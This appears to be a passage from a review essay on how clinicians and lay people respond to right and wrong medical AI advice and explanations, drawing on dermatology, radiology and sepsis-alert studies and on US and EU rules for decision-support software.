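Another approach is to keep the AI's advice the same and corrupt only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians saw an AI's recommended insulin dose with reasons that the researchers had shuffled into nonsense. If clinicians find shuffled reasons as reassuring as real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

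Whatever the method, researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice. They also need to know how people do on the same cases without help, because an AI's natural mistakes tend to fall on difficult cases, which people also get wrong on their own. Low accuracy on those cases therefore doesn't show that the advice did harm.

### Lay people and written explanations

The largest recent experiment of this kind tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. An earlier version of the article, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the detailed results.

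The lay people judged whether each of 12 lesions was a melanoma or a nevus. The AI was wrong on two of them. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. All four showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. One showed nothing else, and the others added a heat map, three similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. In half of the design, people judged each image before seeing the AI's advice, and in the other half they saw the advice first.

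The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, between judging alone and judging with the AI.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Columbia University reports the same main figures, after rounding, for the journal version: a gain of about 13 with written explanations when the AI was right, and a loss of about 21 when it was wrong.

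The displays rank in the same order in every column. Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, which is what happens when an explanation makes people follow the AI more without helping them judge it. These real data show the same effect as the "persuasive concepts" in the earlier invented example. Written explanations had the best overall results only because there were five right predictions for every wrong one.

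The differences between displays are less certain than the pattern suggests. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations did not significantly increase the gain in accuracy when the AI was right (p = 0.18) or the loss when it was wrong (p = 0.11). The two effects combined were significant, meaning that written explanations made people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right (p = 0.03).

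The figures also allow a rough estimate of how good an AI must be before it helps lay people at all. If the AI is right with probability a, the average change with written explanations is:

change = 13.4a − 21.1(1 − a)

This is zero when a is 21.1 / 34.5, or about 0.61. For the prediction alone the break-even point is about 0.63. Below roughly 60 per cent accuracy, people would do better with no AI, whichever of the two displays they saw. (This assumes that they would respond to a worse AI in the same way, which they might not if its mistakes became obvious.)

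The AI helped people avoid false alarms on harmless moles (nevi) but did not help them find cancers. Accuracy on nevi rose by 11 points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Findings written to fit the label

The written explanations matter here because they consisted largely of named findings. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V a diagnosis that a separate network had already made, rightly or wrongly, and asked it to justify that diagnosis from the image using a standard melanoma checklist. The checklist covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time.

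So the label shaped the findings, the reverse of what happens in a concept bottleneck model. When the network mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which was a fair description. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely mentioned signs that were entirely absent, but often relied on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present.

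A lay person who looked for the asymmetry would have found some, so checking the finding would not have revealed that the diagnosis was wrong. Fok and Weld call this gap between findings and diagnosis "plausible but wrong". A bottleneck model can fail in the same way, but at least some of its mistakes begin with a finding that isn't there, and a user who looks can catch those.

Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people given written explanations still gained roughly 10 points more than people given heat maps or similar images, so the quality of the text apparently mattered little to them. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

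### How much the physicians had to lose

The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a common rash) or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was about 79 per cent accurate.

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points or less with every display, and none of the changes were significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes.

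But without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by only about 11 or 12 points. The lay people, who were choosing between two answers, started at 70 per cent, so their accuracy could have fallen much more.

Accuracy also can't show whether the physicians followed the wrong advice. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 cases, and a physician working alone would get 12 of them right. If the physician keeps those 12 answers but replaces the 88 wrong ones with the AI's wrong answers, accuracy stays at 12 per cent, the same as if the physician had ignored the AI. To tell the two situations apart, researchers would have to count how often the final answer matched the AI's.

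There is better evidence that the physicians were cautious in general. With AI, their first choice was right about 33 per cent of the time. Even if all those correct answers were on cases the AI got right, the physicians put its correct diagnosis first in only about 42 per cent of such cases. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent. Many seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list while keeping their own first choice. This is a sensible way to use a second opinion and protects the first choice from bad advice, but copying the AI would have more than doubled their first-choice accuracy.

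Zewe reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone. In the earlier version, written explanations raised their accuracy the least, by 17.7 points. That was about eight points less than the prediction alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The written explanations had a clearer effect on confidence. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

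Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same photographs as the physicians, so both groups did the same task. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (p = 0.04).

This measure has the same weakness as judging over-reliance by the final answer, because it also counts people who would have been wrong anyway. A physician who is right 11.5 per cent of the time and ignores the AI has a 78 per cent chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both of two cases that the AI gets wrong, and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Deferential lay people scored 66 per cent without the AI, compared with 73 per cent for other lay people, but weaker participants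 would be more likely to meet the definition even if nobody listened to the AI.

### Physicians who start from a higher base

A later experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives a better idea of what happens when physicians start with correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions. They answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited. Before they could keep or change their own answer, they had to mark whether each passage supported the model's.

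Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts imply that the model was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so always copying its answers would again have been more accurate. The table uses Schemmer and colleagues' two fractions.

| Physician's view of the citations | Began wrong, switched to the model's right answer | Began right, kept it against the model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
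| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The rows above the bottom one show that physicians relied heavily on their reading of the citations. When they thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they gave up a correct diagnosis in 15 of 23 cases. This pattern is not visible in the bottom row, which looks balanced.

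The software made these physicians judge every passage and highlighted the relevant sentences, so they didn't skip the check as busy clinicians might. Their judgements also helped predict whether the model was right. It answered 93 per cent of questions correctly when they found its citations supportive, compared with 66 per cent when they did not. The check failed in the remaining cases, where a passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. A clinician makes the same kind of mistake by confirming that a lesion has grey patterns and taking this as proof of melanoma.

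The study did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, so the citations may not have caused the switching. A physician already unsure of an answer might be more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their mind. All the answers came with citations, so there is no comparison group without them, and there were only 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the matter by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them.

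Radiologists' responses to written reasoning were less alarming. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients, each from a short description and at least one scan.

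| Output | Final answer matched the model's when it was right | Final answer matched the model's when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the explanation itself was sound and cases where it was faulty. For the list, a match means giving the diagnosis at the top.)

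Radiologists shown the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues say that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table doesn't show that it does this better than the short answer, because radiologists in both groups accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often. The advantage over the short answer seems to come from accepting correct diagnoses more often.

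Part of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80 per cent of the patients when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75 per cent when it gave the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for the reasoning after adjusting for this difference, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at patients for whom all three outputs were right or all three were wrong.

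The list of five did worst, although it most resembles how doctors are taught to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. Each output was wrong about different patients, so some of the difference in results may come from the cases. But Sivaraman and colleagues also found no benefit from offering physicians several treatments to consider, so a longer list of answers may not be a reliable safeguard.

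### Earlier experiments with clinicians

Researchers had seen wrong advice mislead clinicians well before language models wrote the explanations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Judged against an expert consensus, the clinicians' choices were not significantly better overall when they saw recommendations. Wrong recommendations with a brief, easily understood explanation made their choices significantly worse.

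In the same year, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues published *Do as AI say*, in which 265 physicians read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy regardless of its supposed source.

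Jabbour and colleagues (2023) altered the model itself. The Hospitalist reports that they surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, of whom 226 saw explanations and 231 did not. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and the AI rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray.

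Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. They also trained models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Those models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

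This is a severe test of explanations because the heat maps revealed the fault. They highlighted areas irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low-density bones, which are common in old age. But a clinician had to work out that the coloured region indicated bone density, and that bone density was a proxy for age.

A display that named the finding might have made the error more obvious, since few doctors would accept "low bone density" as a reason to diagnose pneumonia, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this. A concept bottleneck model might not have displayed bone density either, because a developer would be unlikely to list it as a sign of pneumonia. If the model leaked information, the patient's age could have influenced the diagnosis through the exact values of plausible concepts, and the clinician would have seen nothing odd.

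*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024), the *Radiology* study whose results on correct advice appeared earlier, tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. *Local* explanations marked the region of the X-ray behind the AI's advice, and *global* ones showed similar images from past cases. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8 per cent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, so neither kind reliably helped physicians reject bad advice. Physicians also accepted the AI's advice faster with local explanations, whether or not it was right.

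### Deciding before seeing the AI

The simplest proposed remedy is for clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, with no change to the concepts or label it shows. Xu and colleagues recommend this, and Columbia University reports that physicians who saw the AI's output first deferred to it noticeably more, particularly when it included written explanations.

The figures in the earlier version are weaker than that recommendation suggests. Showing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant for any of the displays. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, with written explanations. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, about 19 in each, so that increase amounts to three or four people.

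Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders in either group. The two orders aren't fully comparable, because people who judged first gave their final answer with the AI's advice on the screen, while people who saw the advice first gave theirs after it had disappeared.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not prevent over-reliance. The lay people who lost 21 points to wrong predictions with written explanations must have judged the images alone first, since the loss is measured from that judgement. The physicians who abandoned correct answers in 15 of 23 cases had also committed to an answer before they saw the model's. Deciding first does guarantee a record of the clinician's own view, which a hospital would need in order to notice that the AI had changed it.

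### Warnings, training and reliability signals

Other remedies are meant to change how much weight people give the label. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* that warning people about possible errors made them less likely to adopt an AI's bias. A general warning is easy to give, but it applies equally to every case, so it may also lead people to reject good advice. Bogani and colleagues' participants had also read such a warning, and many still followed the wrong labels.

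Training has the same limitation. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered accuracy despite such training.

A *reliability signal* is more specific, because it shows the user how far to trust the label in a particular case. It could be the AI's past record on similar cases. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 lesions, with 72 of 80 right on the trunk and limbs but only 8 of 20 on palms and soles. A dermatologist who would get 14 of those 20 right alone could follow the AI on the first group and ignore it on the second, getting 72 + 14 = 86 right overall. Neither the overall figure of 80 per cent nor a general warning would show the dermatologist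 which lesions to judge without the AI.

A model's confidence is a weaker signal than a record of its results, since a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, every display included the confidence figure, and lay people still lost at least 14 points when the AI was wrong. Rezaeian and colleagues found that adding a probability for each diagnosis barely changed clinicians' accuracy.

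Remedies that act on the concepts would have to make it as easy to check whether a finding is relevant as whether it is present. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and require an explicit check before a user changes an answer. Their experiment shows that the wording of that check matters, because physicians asked whether a passage supported the answer still accepted wrong answers. For a skin lesion, a better question might be whether a harmless mole would also show the grey patterns.

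## Who receives each output in working hospitals

In most of the experiments, the clinician who saw the AI's output also made the decision, but hospitals often divide these tasks among several people. A nurse may watch the screen, a physician may decide on treatment after a phone call, and a ward doctor may read about the alert the next morning. Each sees a different part of the output and can check different things.

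Three well-documented systems screen for hospital patients who are about to get worse. They use electronic records, so the findings used to calculate a score are mostly measurements such as blood pressure, rather than concepts a model predicted from an image.

### A nurse between the model and the physician

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Every hour, a neural network estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Every five minutes, a separate program checks whether the patient already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis. The screen shows each patient as a coloured card: black for sepsis, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. Before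 the launch, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and about seven more were at high risk.

The main user is a rapid response nurse, who carries the display on a tablet and is usually elsewhere in the hospital. When a card turns black or red, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the senior emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse tracks whether staff have done the blood tests and given the antibiotics. Duke chose to route the warnings through a nurse because earlier alerts had caused alarm fatigue among frontline staff without improving outcomes.

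The system doesn't produce reasons for the model's output, so nobody in the relay receives any. Duke's clinical leaders gave interpretability a low priority because sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them. That is a good reason not to ask which cause the model detected, but it doesn't help a physician who doubts that the patient has sepsis at all.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians, starting four months after the launch. Physicians sometimes asked why a patient who didn't look septic was rated high risk. One nurse said, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way."

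The nurses made up for this by collecting their own reasons. One described opening a call with the patient's cough, the lactate test and the antibiotics already given, to show that they had read the record. These findings are real, but the nurse chose them, and they may have had little to do with the score. A physician who finds them unconvincing has judged the nurse's reasons for suspecting sepsis but still doesn't know what the score was based on.

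Nurses also felt uncomfortable judging patients with little information in their records, and sometimes waited for more before phoning. Waiting makes the call easier to justify but uses up some of the time gained by the early warning. Physicians trusted the model less than the nurses did and complained of missed cases and false alarms. They found phone calls harder to ignore than pop-up alerts, though several resented the interruption. Duke later stopped the calls about patients whose physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

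Neither paper reports whether patients did better. Sendak and colleagues give only figures from before the launch, when 62 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within three hours. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, mistakenly presents that figure as part of an improvement.

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California hide patients' deterioration risk scores from ward staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes their system, the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, a logistic regression model estimates the risk that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8 per cent, a nurse working remotely reviews the record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses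 the patient and calls the physician.

Of every 100 patients with a risk of exactly 8 per cent, 92 would not deteriorate in the next 12 hours, so an alert is a reason to check the patient, not a diagnosis. The model also misses about half of the patients who do deteriorate. A low score might falsely reassure a ward nurse, so hiding the scores may prevent this as well as alert fatigue. Two pilot hospitals showed clinicians the scores on a dashboard, but Kaiser dropped the dashboard when it moved to remote monitoring.

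Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 more hospitals one after another, which let Escobar compare patients who reached the threshold before and after their hospital joined. Among patients whose alerts led to a response, 15.8 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 20.4 per cent of those who reached the threshold where the programme wasn't running. After adjustment for age, illness and trends over time, the risk of death was 16 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 22).

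This is a large effect on an important outcome, but it reflects the whole programme, which also gave each hospital rapid response nurses who were on duty day and night and had no patients of their own. Kaiser did not randomise patients, and Escobar could not find consistent changes in treatment that would explain the lower mortality. A general change in the hospitals' culture remains a possible cause. Escobar also cites a smaller randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which showing clinicians an alert shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care.

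### Alerts with reasons at the bedside

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) sends sepsis alerts directly to the treating clinicians. Johns Hopkins used it at five hospitals. The clinician opens a page in the patient's record, reads the measurements behind the alert, then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it.

A star marks the measurements that most affected the model's prediction. To choose them, the software replaces each value with the population average and measures how much the predicted risk changes. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.60. It would be 0.35 with an average lactate level and 0.57 with an average temperature. Lactate changes the risk by 0.25 and temperature by only 0.03, so lactate is more likely to get a star.

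*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS at one of the hospitals. The clinicians had little time to explore features such as the stars, and they didn't think understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decision. Their trust came from watching the system work, colleagues' recommendations and studies of its accuracy.

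These answers look very different from those of the Emory clinicians, who all rated transparency as important, though most had never used AI at work. The setting may matter too. Unlike a dermatologist looking at a photograph, a clinician at the bedside can examine the patient and has often seen the blood results already, so a starred lactate level may add little.

The TREWS clinicians did want to check the alert itself against the patient. In response to their feedback, the developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This gave clinicians something they could check but reduced the warning time, as did the Duke nurses' practice of waiting before phoning.

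*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) tracked the use of TREWS across 469,419 patient visits. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of the alerts, an unusually high share. The published counts also show how selective the clinicians were. The right-hand column is calculated by subtraction, and "sepsis" means that the patient's record met criteria applied afterwards.

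| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose alert a clinician evaluated | about 7,600 | about 20,600 |
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 (71%) | 5,256 (about 25%) |
| Clinician did not confirm sepsis | about 2,200 (29%) | about 15,400 (about 75%) |

Clinicians turned down wrong alerts at about 2.5 times the rate of right ones. In the 2022 melanoma study, dermatologists judging a much more accurate system turned down wrong outputs at a little under twice the rate of right ones. Only about 27 per cent of the evaluated alerts were right, so clinicians had far more wrong ones to filter out. By the team-accuracy formula, they judged about 74 per cent of these patients correctly (0.27 × 0.71 + 0.73 × 0.75), compared with 27 per cent if they had confirmed every alert. The criteria are an imperfect standard, since early treatment may have kept some patients from meeting them. Every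 clinician could see the starred measurements, so it is not known how much the stars contributed.

Clinicians also dismiss alerts for patients who do have sepsis. Henry and colleagues studied 2,463 sepsis patients who went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics and whose alerts were promptly evaluated. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts. Dismissals were more likely when key symptoms of sepsis were absent, and on evening and night shifts. Checking an alert against the patient's current findings can therefore mislead clinicians when the disease is still developing. For example, a clinician may correctly find no fever, but one may appear two hours later.

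When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, the sepsis patient's first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when they dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it. Part of that gap could exist without TREWS, because clinicians both confirm and treat obvious sepsis quickly. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits TREWS with lower mortality in a "trial", but the hospitals did not randomise patients to it. The same article contrasts TREWS with the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts were so often false that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of them in 2023.

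### Accurate systems that physicians ignored

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, physicians could choose whether to open SHAKED, an AI system that combines several language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, one with the system and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units (p = 0.99). Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with SHAKED, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.077).

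Use of SHAKED fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the study. The odds that a physician would open it also fell by 28 per cent with each extra hour on shift. For example, a physician with a 60 per cent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29 per cent chance after four hours and a 10 per cent chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the overall decline in use to tiredness during shifts. That can't be the whole explanation, because physicians were presumably no further into their shifts in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learnt which cases the tool helped with. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. A display of findings can help only if physicians open the page.

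*A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, 2026) covers what is apparently the same system at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa. The system's developers say it shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The trial with a comparison unit found neither a shorter stay nor a significant improvement in consultation time, though the developers may have measured different things over a longer period.

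Showing every physician the output doesn't ensure that it affects treatment either. In the randomised MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, physicians saw a risk score after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. ReachMD reports that the score predicted outcomes well (AUC 0.84), yet treatment plans changed for only one of 644 patients. Having physicians decide before they see the AI's output is a common proposal for preventing over-reliance, and in this trial they hardly relied on the score at all. A bare risk score also doesn't indicate what to do, as one of the HIV clinicians complained.

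Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tries to limit interruptions instead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes its language-model tool, which gives a green, yellow or red rating and sends an alert only when needed. In one case, a red rating helped a clinician notice and remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The rating applies to the clinician's own plan, so the clinician at least knows what it refers to.

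Evidence from live use remains scarce. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that only eight of its 20 studies tested a system live or prospectively.

### Findings without a diagnosis

Unlike Sepsis Watch, some imaging products report findings without combining them into one diagnosis. Annalise CXR lists what it detects on a chest X-ray, such as fluid around a lung or a badly placed tube, and the radiologist decides what the findings mean together.

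In a 2021 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Seah, Tang and colleagues tested the underlying model, which covered 127 findings. Twenty radiologists read X-rays with and without it. Their average AUC for detecting the findings rose from 0.713 without the model to 0.808 with it, while the model alone reached 0.957. The study did not measure whether patients then received the right diagnosis or treatment.

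When the screen shows findings but no overall diagnosis, a radiologist has no diagnosis to copy. Nobody has to check whether the findings drive the diagnosis either, which is difficult for a concept bottleneck model with leakage. But whether an output counts as a finding or a diagnosis depends on the user. "Collapsed lung" is a finding to a radiologist working out why a patient is breathless, but close to a final diagnosis for the emergency physician who has to treat it.

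### What each recipient can check

The table shows what different people and other software receive, and what can go wrong. Cells marked E are based on evidence, with its origin given, and cells marked R are based on reasoning. The last row includes COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor to which a hospital team added a language model. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that clinicians accepted the combined tool more readily.

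| Recipient | Output received | What they can verify | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist reader | Diagnosis and findings (E, melanoma studies) | Whether a finding is visible, though specialists often disagree (E, melanoma studies) | Accepting wrong diagnoses (E, melanoma studies) |
| Generalist | Diagnosis, sometimes with marked areas (E, chest X-ray experiments) | Whether a marked area looks abnormal, but not specialist findings (R) | Accepting a finding they can't recognise (R) |
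| Monitoring nurse | Risk level (E, Sepsis Watch) | The patient's record, but not the model's reasons (E, Sepsis Watch) | Waiting too long to call (E, Sepsis Watch) |
| Physician who takes the call | Risk level and the nurse's summary (E, Sepsis Watch) | The patient's condition (E, Sepsis Watch) | Mistaking their own suspicion for a second opinion (R) |
| Referring clinician | The specialist's conclusion in a letter (R) | Whether it fits the patient's history (R) | Not realising that AI contributed (R) |
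| Patient | Diagnosis and treatment plan (R) | Facts about their own history (R) | Distrusting a sound decision because AI suggested the diagnosis (E, imaginary consultations) |
| Safety auditor | Alert counts and treatment times (E, Sepsis Watch) | Alerts against later diagnoses (E, TREWS) | Taking prompt treatment as proof that the alerts were right (R) |
| Downstream software | Another model's score (E, COMPOSER) | Only what its developers programmed it to check (R) | Treating an uncertain label as a fact (R) |

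The rows on referring clinicians and patients are based mostly on reasoning, because studies of deployed systems focus on the staff who use the screen. Auditors have the best chance of finding systematic errors, but only if the hospital keeps the right records. The weekly reports on Sepsis Watch covered the number of patients and how promptly they received each part of their treatment. To learn whether displaying findings helps, an auditor would also need records of the findings shown, the clinician's view before the alert, and the eventual diagnosis.

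### A label that travels without its concepts

One Duke physician complained that blood cultures seemed to weigh heavily in the algorithm. Whenever they ordered one, they expected a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Sendak and colleagues confirm that the model's inputs include actions clinicians take when they suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, because these improve its predictions.

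Suppose a patient has a cough and a mild fever. The physician puts the chance of sepsis at 20 per cent and orders a blood culture to be safe. The card turns red and the nurse phones. How much should the physician's estimate change?

Suppose red cards are four times as common among patients with sepsis as among those without it. A 20 per cent chance of sepsis is odds of 1 to 4. A red card multiplies those odds by four, giving 1 to 1, so the chance of sepsis rises to 50 per cent.

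But if the culture order turned the card red, the alert may only reflect the physician's own suspicion. Among patients who have just had a culture ordered, red cards might be equally common with and without sepsis. The multiplier would then be 1, and the chance of sepsis would stay at 20 per cent. The physician can't tell which calculation applies, because the card doesn't show why it turned red.

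Clinicians who read the record later know even less. After the emergency physician decides to treat, the nurse writes a note for the admitting team. The ward doctor reads that the system flagged the patient and that the emergency physician agreed. These look like two independent opinions that the patient has sepsis, but both may come from one physician's decision to order a precautionary test. The ward doctor may then continue antibiotics that the patient doesn't need.

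A short line beside the risk level, such as "main reason: blood culture ordered", would have warned both doctors. The stars in TREWS could do the same if such an order were among the inputs. A concept bottleneck model might not help, because "culture ordered", like bone density in the chest X-ray experiment, would probably not be on its list of concepts.

The problem also occurs outside Duke. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases overall. This fell to 63 per cent when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability therefore came from clinicians' existing suspicions.

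### What the rules require users to see

American law deals with explanations mainly through its rules on which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from certain devices, must display or analyse medical information, and must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

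The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To satisfy the last condition, it recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, its inputs, how the algorithm works, and the data and studies behind it. It also recommends that the software show users the relevant patient information and tell them if any is missing. The revision relaxed the policy on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

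A system that analyses images can't qualify for the exemption by showing its findings. Even if Chanda and colleagues' melanoma system listed every criterion correctly, it would still fail the condition on images. It would need to go through the FDA's process for medical devices, which doesn't generally require a list of named findings.

Software for urgent decisions is also unlikely to qualify for the exemption, because the FDA thinks clinicians making time-critical decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The interviews with TREWS users support that view. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials so that Sepsis Watch would count as decision support and not as a diagnostic device, but that was years before the current guidance. Today, a new sepsis alert that gave no reasons would have difficulty meeting the independent review condition.

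The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to the risk of over-relying on them, and being able to override or stop them.

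Neither article yet applies to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as 2 August 2028. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list, which had an original start date of 2 August 2026 that the Commission proposed delaying to as late as 2 December 2027.

Neither article requires a system to name findings. A system that gives only a label could comply if its instructions and design let people interpret and override the label. The information required by Article 13 also goes to the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. In a relay like Duke's, the hospital might pass it to the nurse with the tablet, but the physician who answers the phone and the ward doctor who reads the note would get it only if the hospital passed it to them too.
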